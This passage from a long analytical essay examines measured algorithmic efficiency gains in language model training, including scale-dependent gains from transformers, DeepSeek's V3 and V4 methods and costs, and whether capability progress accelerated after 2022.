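Small developers gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10^16 FLOP may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of Moore's law. Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, instead of 21,400-fold. That is 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

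The slower rate is more relevant to a legal limit on the size of training runs, because developers under the limit could not reach the scale where these methods save the most compute. Forethought concludes that such a limit would remain effective for longer than a threefold yearly efficiency gain suggests.

### How growth in compute can look like invention

A race to build larger models could raise measured efficiency. In the version of the study that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A 30-fold increase in compute therefore raised the gain by a factor of 4.1, so the gain grows roughly as C^0.42, where C is compute.

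If developers invented nothing and trained the same transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by a factor of 4.1^0.42, or about 1.8, each year. If compute grew eightfold a year, the factor would be 2.4. If compute stopped growing, the factor would be 1.0, meaning no progress.

The exponent is uncertain, but other values give similar results. The gain grows as C^(α_new/α_old − 1), where C is the newer model's compute. With the latest fitted values, that exponent is 0.39, which gives a yearly gain of 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues project a gain of 63% a year, or 1.6-fold.

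This effect could account for more than half of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. But it doesn't show that competition raised the estimates for models released after ChatGPT. Frontier developers had already abandoned LSTMs by then, and the later estimates compare transformers with one another. Faster growth in compute would inflate those estimates only if newer methods also made the curve steeper.

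Measured efficiency gains depend on the older design used for comparison, which is a general problem for measuring progress. For example, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, improves in efficiency by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary dense transformer, the same series does not improve at all if mixture-of-experts always saves a factor of two in compute. Both comparisons are correct, but efficiency measured against an old design can keep improving for as long as compute grows, even if no one finds a better method than the one already in use.

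### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The conclusion depends on a long extrapolation from small models. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho notes that the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTMs stopping below 10^17. He adds that the curves then extend to 10^23. The slopes might change over those five or more orders of magnitude. He finds the general argument persuasive but does not want to rely too heavily on one study.

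Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total efficiency gain would change if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller. When the curve still had to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second test is too harsh because it allows curves that don't fit the experimental results. But even the first range covers almost two orders of magnitude, so any particular total is much less certain than the finding that the LSTM scales worse.

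The original transformer results offer a rough check at a larger scale. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched or beat a translation system that had used 7.7 × 10^19, an efficiency gain of at least 23-fold. The gain for a larger version was about 50-fold. According to Forethought, the fitted curves predict a 91-fold gain at the compute used when the transformer appeared. This is higher than both measured gains, but translation is a different task. Both gains are still clearly larger than the 7.9-fold measured on tiny models.

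The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than their single-layer version at every size, but they acknowledge that an exhaustive search was beyond their budget. They also point out that plain gradient descent looked hopeless for transformers until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

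Both designs process passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments miss any advantage that transformers have on long documents. The experiments also leave out better training data and all of post-training. Since Ho's guess of tenfold efficiency progress a year includes both, he does not think this study refutes it.

### Other methods tested at more than one size

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, proposed a similar distinction between methods that depend on compute and those that do not. They tested it on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. They measured each method's gain as the number of steps the unmodified model took, divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss.

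| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention calculation share data) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention (same calculation, with less movement of data) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
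| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification, because the compute-dependent methods did badly in the small model and better in the larger one. But neither method had a gain above 1 in either model, so the experiment does not show a scale at which they pay off. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost almost half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. They also seem to depend on scale, but in the opposite direction, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

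The published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, lower than the unmodified model's 3.54. By the study's definition, sparse attention's gain should therefore be at least 1, but the study reports 0.96. The study also stopped training long before the models had finished learning (a full run takes about 600,000 steps), so a method that only speeds up early training would look more useful than it is.

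FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 but left the compute almost unchanged. Its efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on whether efficiency is measured in training time or compute.

The available evidence suggests that better optimizers give a nearly constant gain as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes with AdamW and with plain gradient descent, and found little difference in how quickly the models improved with compute. They report that studies of Muon, a newer optimizer, also found minimal changes in this rate. In practice, AdamW's advantage may still grow with compute, because plain gradient descent worked well only when the model processed a few passages at a time, and large training runs need to process many at once to keep thousands of processors busy.

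The gain from mixture-of-experts is more disputed. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant gain of at most twofold, based on studies that mostly compared models of one size or kept the number of experts fixed. Forethought points to later work that finds larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates are inconsistent, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but in both studies the advantage over a dense model grows with compute.

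This matters for the period after 2022, when many developers adopted mixture-of-experts designs. If the gain grows with compute, newer models are improving relative to dense transformers, partly because their training runs are larger, and the earlier comparison would no longer show zero progress.

Other methods may lose their value as training runs grow. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering training text helps at small scale, but that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

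Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better on larger models, but nobody has measured f(C) for it. One reason to expect this is that a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. With eight tries per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time finds a correct answer to about 8% of the problems, while one that succeeds 25% of the time finds a correct answer to 90%. The same training method therefore gives a stronger model far more to learn from. Forethought also reports that small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. A clean experiment would be hard to design because the result depends on every earlier stage of training.

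### A record at a fixed scale

If most gains depended on growing compute, progress on a model of fixed size should be slow. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible, tests this. Contestants cannot benefit from a larger training run, so they must find better methods or faster code.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5-fold a year, and attributes the fall to algorithmic progress. Training time also falls when chips and code get faster, so this figure doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that progress at small scale has been slow. In Byrnes's rough breakdown of a similar fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, learning methods accounted for only a fivefold reduction over seven years.

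Gains on the speedrun have also become expensive. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that each 1% increase in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. At that price, doubling the speed would take about 70 such improvements and cost about $175,000. METR also gave the task to AI agents, which found some improvements cheaply but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Neither result shows what share of the improvements would carry over to a frontier model.

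### Whether growing compute steers research

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers what scale dependence means for the usual way of measuring progress, which treats capability as algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute. The appendix offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(algorithmic quality, compute) × compute

Suppose that algorithmic quality is 100 and compute is 10, in arbitrary units. There is only enough compute to use 10 units of algorithmic quality, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and better algorithms would not raise it. Doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400. Someone using the ordinary formula would see capability quadruple while compute doubled, and would wrongly conclude that the algorithms had become twice as good.

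Gundlach and colleagues' total varies a lot with a small change in the exponents, so the appendix goes too far in calling their evidence against the ordinary formula conclusive. The appendix also raises a different explanation for their finding. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large training runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have put more effort into methods for small runs, as university groups do to some extent today. Progress at small scale would then have been slow because researchers chose to work on other methods, rather than because there were few improvements to find.

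Competition could influence which methods companies look for. A company planning to train with ten times as much compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work at that scale, and its larger experiments make them easier to recognise. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today, because the gap is so wide at current scales. But a method that works well at large scale may look useless or even harmful at the smallest scales, so a laboratory that can run only small experiments might discard it.

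## What DeepSeek's models show

DeepSeek gives outsiders an unusually clear view of efficiency gains under competition. The leading American companies rarely disclose how large their models are or how much text they trained on, but DeepSeek publishes both, along with detailed reports on its methods. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to the best American models on some tasks, at a stated training cost of under $6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025. Commentators have attributed the savings to ordinary progress, a shortage of chips in China and training on the outputs of American models.

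### V3 beside Llama 3.1 405B

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, with active parameters as N, gives its training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that trained on about as much text, so it took 11 times as much compute. DeepSeek put the base versions of both models, before post-training, through the same tests:

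| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | About 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Text prediction, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
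| Reading comprehension (RACE-High) | 51.3 | 56.8 |

V3 was well ahead in mathematics and programming, slightly behind in text prediction and further behind in reading comprehension. At equal performance, the compute saving is therefore a little under 11-fold for text prediction and more than 11-fold for mathematics.

Much of the saving probably comes from the mixture-of-experts design. By the fitted Chinchilla law, a dense model with 37 billion parameters, trained on as much text as V3, would have a loss about 0.06 higher than Llama's. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 0.02 bits per byte, but the measured gap was only 0.006. V3 therefore predicts text about as well as a considerably larger dense model, although better training text could also explain part of this.

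The 11-fold difference is a poor measure of the pace of progress. Meta had released Llama 3.1 only five months before V3, so an 11-fold gain in that time would mean a gain of more than 300-fold a year. Mixture-of-experts designs already existed, and Meta had chosen not to use one. The comparison mostly shows how much two companies' methods can differ at about the same time.

### How each method saves compute, memory or time

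In most of V3's layers, every token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 specialised ones. The model scores how well each specialised expert suits the token and picks the top eight. DeepSeek calls these experts "fine-grained" because it uses many small ones instead of a few large ones, which allows far more combinations (about 400 trillion per layer). V3 uses one-eighteenth of the compute that a dense model with 671 billion parameters would need for the same text. The efficiency gain is smaller than 18-fold, because the dense model would perform better.

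A mixture-of-experts model wastes hardware if most tokens go to a few popular experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers an expert's routing score when it receives too many tokens and raises it when it receives too few. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, replacing the penalty with this method raised the programming score from 40.2 to 46.3, although the MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

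Multi-head latent attention, which V3 adopted from DeepSeek-V2, saves memory when the model is running. A transformer keeps information about every earlier token in a key-value cache, which it uses to process later tokens. Ordinary attention with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, and reconstructs the rest when needed. At two bytes per number, this shrinks the cache for a 128,000-token conversation from about 512 gigabytes to 9. The Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek uses have 80 gigabytes of memory each. This calculation gives a reduction of 98%, while *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives up to 93.3%. Any such figure depends on the older design used for comparison.

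Low-precision training saves time and memory. DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can ruin the accuracy of the others. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small blocks to limit this error, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Low precision doesn't change the number of operations, so it doesn't contribute to the 11-fold saving in FLOP.

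Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. It adds roughly one layer to V3's 61 during training, and DeepSeek can discard that layer afterwards or use it to write answers faster. DeepSeek tested the method on two models:

| Test | 16 billion parameters, without and with | 229 billion parameters, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, bits per byte | 0.729, 0.729 | 0.658, 0.657 |
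| HumanEval | 20.7, 26.8 | 44.5, 53.7 |
| Mathematical word problems | 25.4, 31.4 | 72.3, 74.0 |
| MMLU | 50.0, 53.3 | 67.5, 66.6 |

The method barely changes text prediction but clearly improves programming, a concrete case of the gap between text-prediction and benchmark estimates of efficiency.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to its models with V3.2 in late 2025. The computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of the input's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small scoring network, the "lightning indexer", that for each token rates all the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 highest-rated ones to the main attention calculation. Near the end of a 128,000-token input, that is one token in 62. The indexer still rates every earlier token, but each rating takes little computation.

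DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model by training it on another 946 billion tokens, about 6% of V3's original training text. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor and cost much less to run on long inputs. DeepSeek used extra training compute to reduce inference compute, so a study that measured only training efficiency would show a small decline.

For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek uses the method described earlier, which scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. The older standard method also trains a second model, the value model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the value model is usually about as large as the main model, so dropping it saves a good deal of memory and computation. The report gives no overall figure for the saving. Generating the answers still requires as much computation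 as before, and this step takes most of the time in this kind of training.

### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. It assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Pre-training accounts for 96% of this cost, and post-training for about $10,000.

The V3 report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of owning chips that the final run did not use. The post-training figure is especially incomplete because V3 learned to reason partly from the outputs of an R1-series model, and the figure leaves out the cost of training that model.

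Dario Amodei made a similar point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, concluding that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that the company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he valued at around $1 billion. If that count is right, the 2,048 chips used for V3's final run were about 4% of DeepSeek's total and, at the same valuation, would have cost about $41 million to buy.

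R1's low cost needs the same correction. Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million covers only the reinforcement learning, which started from a base model, V3, that had already cost $5.3 million in computer time. Amodei also thought producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap. He said this was because reasoning training was new, and companies were spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

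DeepSeek soon spent more on post-training relative to pre-training. V3's post-training took 0.2% as many chip-hours as its pre-training, while V3.2's post-training had a budget of more than 10% of its pre-training cost. The ratio rose at least 50-fold in a year, so V3's ratio was a poor guide to how much post-training later models would need.

### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". His team had estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress raised efficiency about 1.68-fold a year. He guessed that the rate had since risen to about fourfold a year, a figure that apparently includes engineering and hardware improvements.

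He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months before he wrote. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have become three to four times cheaper to train by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in compute. A model like V3 could therefore cost about eight times less than Sonnet without beating the trend.

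The argument is sound as arithmetic, but it depends on a cost that Amodei did not disclose. Three possible values show how much this matters. The yearly gains below allow for his twofold difference in quality:

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Times V3's stated cost | Yearly gain over 12 months | Yearly gain over 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold |
| $30 million | 5.4 | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
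| $50 million | 9.0 | 4.5-fold | 7.4-fold |

All of these rates fall within the published estimates for the field, so V3 is not strong evidence of a sudden jump, but it does not confirm a fourfold rate either. The twofold difference in quality was Amodei's own judgment, and he ran a competing company and was arguing for tighter export controls.

A statistical comparison of developers supports the view that DeepSeek was unexceptional. After adjusting for release date, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft.

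These estimates are averages over each company's models up to March 2025, based on one benchmark, so they are weak evidence about V3 in particular. Microsoft's Phi models probably account for much of its figure, because the compute count excludes the work of generating their synthetic text. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so counting all its parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate its compute 18-fold and make DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is.

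### Chip scarcity as a spur

Since 2022, American export controls have limited which chips Nvidia can sell to China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

V3's communication software is the best evidence for this. The H800, which was legal to export to China until October 2023, has slower links to other chips than the H100, the version sold elsewhere. Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. In V3's training, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek rewrote its software to do both at once, limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and wrote low-level instructions to manage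 the traffic. A company with faster links would have had less reason to do this work.

But these changes made fuller use of the chips without reducing the number of operations in the training run. The methods that did reduce operations are useful to any developer, and one of them, mixture-of-experts, came from American researchers who were not short of chips. Even if a chip shortage forced DeepSeek to improve its engineering, the shortage may have had little effect on algorithmic efficiency as most studies measure it.

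Amodei rejected the scarcity explanation. DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as a major American company, based on the reported figures. He said that export controls "were not the main factor" and credited talented engineers. His argument depends on the unconfirmed count of 50,000 chips, and a company with half as many chips as its rivals could still feel pressure to use them efficiently.

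DeepSeek's reports describe a shortage of compute mainly as a handicap. The V3.2 report says the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and lists too little compute for post-training among the causes. It refers to open developers in general and does not mention export controls. Still, a lack of compute can both encourage a company to find more efficient methods and leave it further behind.

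The effect of competition is harder to test than the effect of chip scarcity. DeepSeek was competing with better-funded companies throughout, so there is no period without competition to compare with. A Chinese company with unlimited chips might have developed the same methods to offer good models cheaply.

### What distillation could explain

By January 2025, there were reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Amodei took no position on them and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the sake of argument.

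DeepSeek says in the R1 report that V3's pre-training used only ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it says some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies intentionally including such answers in the final phase of pre-training.

This account establishes that V3's training text included some OpenAI output, but not how much, or whether DeepSeek collected any on purpose. Any company that gathered web pages after ChatGPT's release would have picked up similar text. This web text could explain V3's advantage over Llama only if V3's training text contained more of it than Llama's or DeepSeek used it better.

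V3's results on text prediction are evidence against distillation as the main explanation. The test text came from the Pile, which was published in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Training on chatbot answers should do little to help a model predict this text, yet V3 nearly matched Llama with one-eleventh of the compute. Distillation could more easily explain part of V3's lead in mathematics and programming, where chatbot answers resemble the test questions.

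R1's reasoning is also hard to attribute to direct copying. As Amodei noted, OpenAI showed o1's users only the final answers, so a rival could not simply collect its chains of thought. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3's base model without worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and in the correct format. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

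R1-Zero still depended on what the base model had already learned. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of that reasoning may have come from other companies' models.

DeepSeek has certainly used distillation between its own models. For V3.2, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used their outputs to train the final model. The final model's training compute therefore doesn't include the compute used to train the specialists.

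### V4 and the spread of methods

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and a general version in August. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, and the same formula gives their pre-training compute:

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
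| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks. V3.2 is the same size as V3 and had slightly more training, so V4-Flash achieved this with about 1.4 times less compute. The efficiency gain is at least that large, since V4-Flash is also the better model. But a threefold yearly gain would have cut the compute needed for equal performance more than fourfold in the 16 months after V3.

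DeepSeek used much of its progress to make its models cheaper to run. V4-Flash uses 2.8 times fewer parameters per token than V3, and DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as much text. Progress between these models would therefore look faster when measured by price than by training compute.

V4's new attention methods take the same approach. Some layers compress the stored information for each short run of tokens into one entry, then select the most relevant entries. Others compress much longer runs and use every entry. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these usually matter most for predicting the next one. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the key-value cache that V3.2 needs, even though it uses more parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%, respectively. The savings are smaller on short inputs, where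 attention accounts for less of the computation.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind the best closed models, judging by its results against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Amodei had put V3 level with American models 7 to 10 months older. The two figures come from rival companies using different tests, so they don't show that DeepSeek has been catching up.

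V4 also uses methods from other developers. DeepSeek switched to the Muon optimizer, which outside researchers had published, because it sped up learning and made training more stable. It adopted attention sinks, which let part of the attention calculation ignore earlier tokens when none of them is useful, and cited OpenAI among others for the technique. It also modified an existing way of connecting layers that had made large models unstable during training.

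There is less evidence that rivals have adopted DeepSeek's later methods. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) and *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), both from Chinese developers, cite V3.2 and propose their own sparse attention methods. The citations show that the developers knew about DeepSeek's work, but they may already have been pursuing the same idea. Amodei predicted in 2025 that American laboratories would soon apply any of DeepSeek's innovations that they had not already discovered. Those laboratories publish too little about their designs for outsiders to tell which innovations they borrowed.

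## Whether efficiency gains sped up after 2022

DeepSeek's models fit almost any of the published rates, so finding out whether progress sped up takes evidence from the whole field. Most recent estimates are higher than the threefold figure for 2012 to 2023, but hardly any two of them measure the same thing:

| Estimate | What it measures | Years covered | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
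| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a fixed loss in text prediction | 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, reconstructed from small experiments | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 (2.2 in an earlier version) | Not given |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Training compute for a fixed score on easy benchmarks, in small runs | 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 | Not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for tasks of a fixed length | 2019 to 2025 | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
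| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability, most capable models | 2023 to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho's survey for Epoch AI | Personal judgment, including post-training | Recent years | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's overall guess | Least training compute that matches an earlier model | 2023 to 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters needed for a fixed benchmark score | 2023 to 2024 | 12 | Not given |
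| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of a fixed score, after removing hardware and margins | 2024 to 2025 | 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

Only the first two rows mainly cover the years before 2022. Both use text-prediction loss, the only measure of training efficiency with a consistent record that far back. The other rows mostly use benchmarks, prices or model size.

Two of the estimates run from 2019 to 2025, but each gives a single average for the whole period. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace, but only with cutoffs no later than 2020. Xiao and colleagues compared trends before and after ChatGPT, but for model size and without margins of error. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, lists the main estimates of efficiency growth but includes no such comparison, and neither does Epoch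 AI's list of its own work up to that month.

### The break in April 2024

The closest thing to a test measures capability instead of efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the most capable models and found that the lines fit best when they met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

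Ho, Denain and colleagues had decided to count a change as an acceleration only if the rate at least doubled, and this one fell just short. They had also tested the procedure on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling within two or three months. But when the simulated trend never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even a ratio slightly above 2 would therefore have been weak evidence by itself. They also point out that a real acceleration might be gradual, with no single breakpoint.

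Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the analysis with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines fit better than one in about 90% of resamples of the data on one standard criterion, and in about 80% on another that penalises extra parameters more heavily. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth, steadily steepening curve. The date of the change is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

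This version reaches back before ChatGPT, but only just. Of the 17 models that set a record in the data, four came out before November 2022. Some of the records show how much the slower rate depends on one long pause:

| Model | Release | ECI score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
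| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118 to 131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140 to 144 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152 to 158 |

Between Gopher and GPT-4, the best score rose by about 22 points in 15 months, or 17 points a year, which is slightly faster than the rate after the break. After GPT-4, the best score rose by less than one point in nearly a year. So the break may partly mark the end of a lull after an unusually strong model, rather than a pace the field had never reached. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. If we start from GPT-3.5 instead of Gopher, the rate up to GPT-4 is only 7 points a year.

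The same problem is worse in the study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Their main data start in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so their "before" period seems to last little more than a year and to fall mostly within the lull.

### Whether the faster pace lasted

Two later analyses make a chance result less likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 onward. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without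 reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

The faster line has stayed accurate since. It predicts a score of about 165 for early September 2026, and Epoch AI gave OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 that month.

METR's time horizons show a similar change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that the horizon used to double every seven months but had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. Annual growth therefore rose from roughly threefold to tenfold. Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration in METR's data, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

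The time horizon is only partial confirmation, because developers have concentrated on programming and mathematics, and progress in those areas raises both measures. A rise from 145 to 150 on the ECI also may not represent as much improvement as a rise from 120 to 125, because the spacing depends on the formula that links capability to benchmark scores. A different formula could make the same history look straighter or more curved.

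### From capability to efficiency

Faster progress in capability could come from faster growth in compute, so it doesn't by itself show that methods improved faster. None of these studies splits the rates before and after the break into the two parts. A rough split is possible with the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues used for their sixfold estimate, in which capability rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

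yearly efficiency gain = exp(yearly rise in capability / k) / yearly growth in compute

With their average k of 0.168 and compute growing fivefold a year throughout, the gain is exp(0.352/0.168)/5, or about 1.6-fold a year, before April 2024. Afterwards it is exp(0.689/0.168)/5, or about 12-fold. The other two rows use values from individual Llama families:

| k | Capability from compute, per year | Left for methods, before and after | Efficiency gain before | Efficiency gain after |
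|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 and 0.50 | 4-fold | 62-fold |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.08 and 0.42 | 1.6-fold | 12-fold |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.03 and 0.37 | 1.2-fold | 6-fold |

The change looks much larger in the yearly contribution of methods than in the capability scores. Compute contributes the same amount in both periods, so the whole difference must come from methods. With k at 0.168, their yearly contribution grows about fivefold when capability growth only doubles.

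The size of each figure depends heavily on k, but there is an acceleration in every row. Faster growth in compute could explain it only if that growth had risen from 5-fold to an extraordinary 37-fold a year, which is what it would have taken for the efficiency gain to stay at 1.6-fold.

The available data on individual models point the other way. Epoch AI lists rough training compute figures of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 2.7 × 10^25 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, so compute grew much less than fivefold a year between these models. Putting their capability scores into the same formula gives an efficiency gain of 2.2-fold a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 38-fold a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Given the uncertainty in GPT-5's compute alone, the second figure could be anywhere from 14-fold to over 100-fold.

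Rates like these are hard to believe as measures of invention. They also depend on values of k from Meta's models, most of which are far less capable than GPT-5. If gaining a unit of capability takes less compute at the top of the scale, all the later figures are too high.

The difference from the years before 2022 is less striking. An efficiency gain of 1.6-fold a year in 2023 and early 2024 would be slower than the threefold estimate for 2012 to 2023. Over the slow and fast periods together, capability rose by an average of 0.55 units a year, which implies an efficiency gain of about fivefold a year. This is higher than threefold, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of both estimates.

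### What the calculation counts as efficiency

Anything that raises scores but isn't counted in training compute is counted as an efficiency gain. The largest such factor is probably the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. Ho and Berg found a roughly tenfold gain in the first reasoning models, and longer thinking accounted for about half of it.

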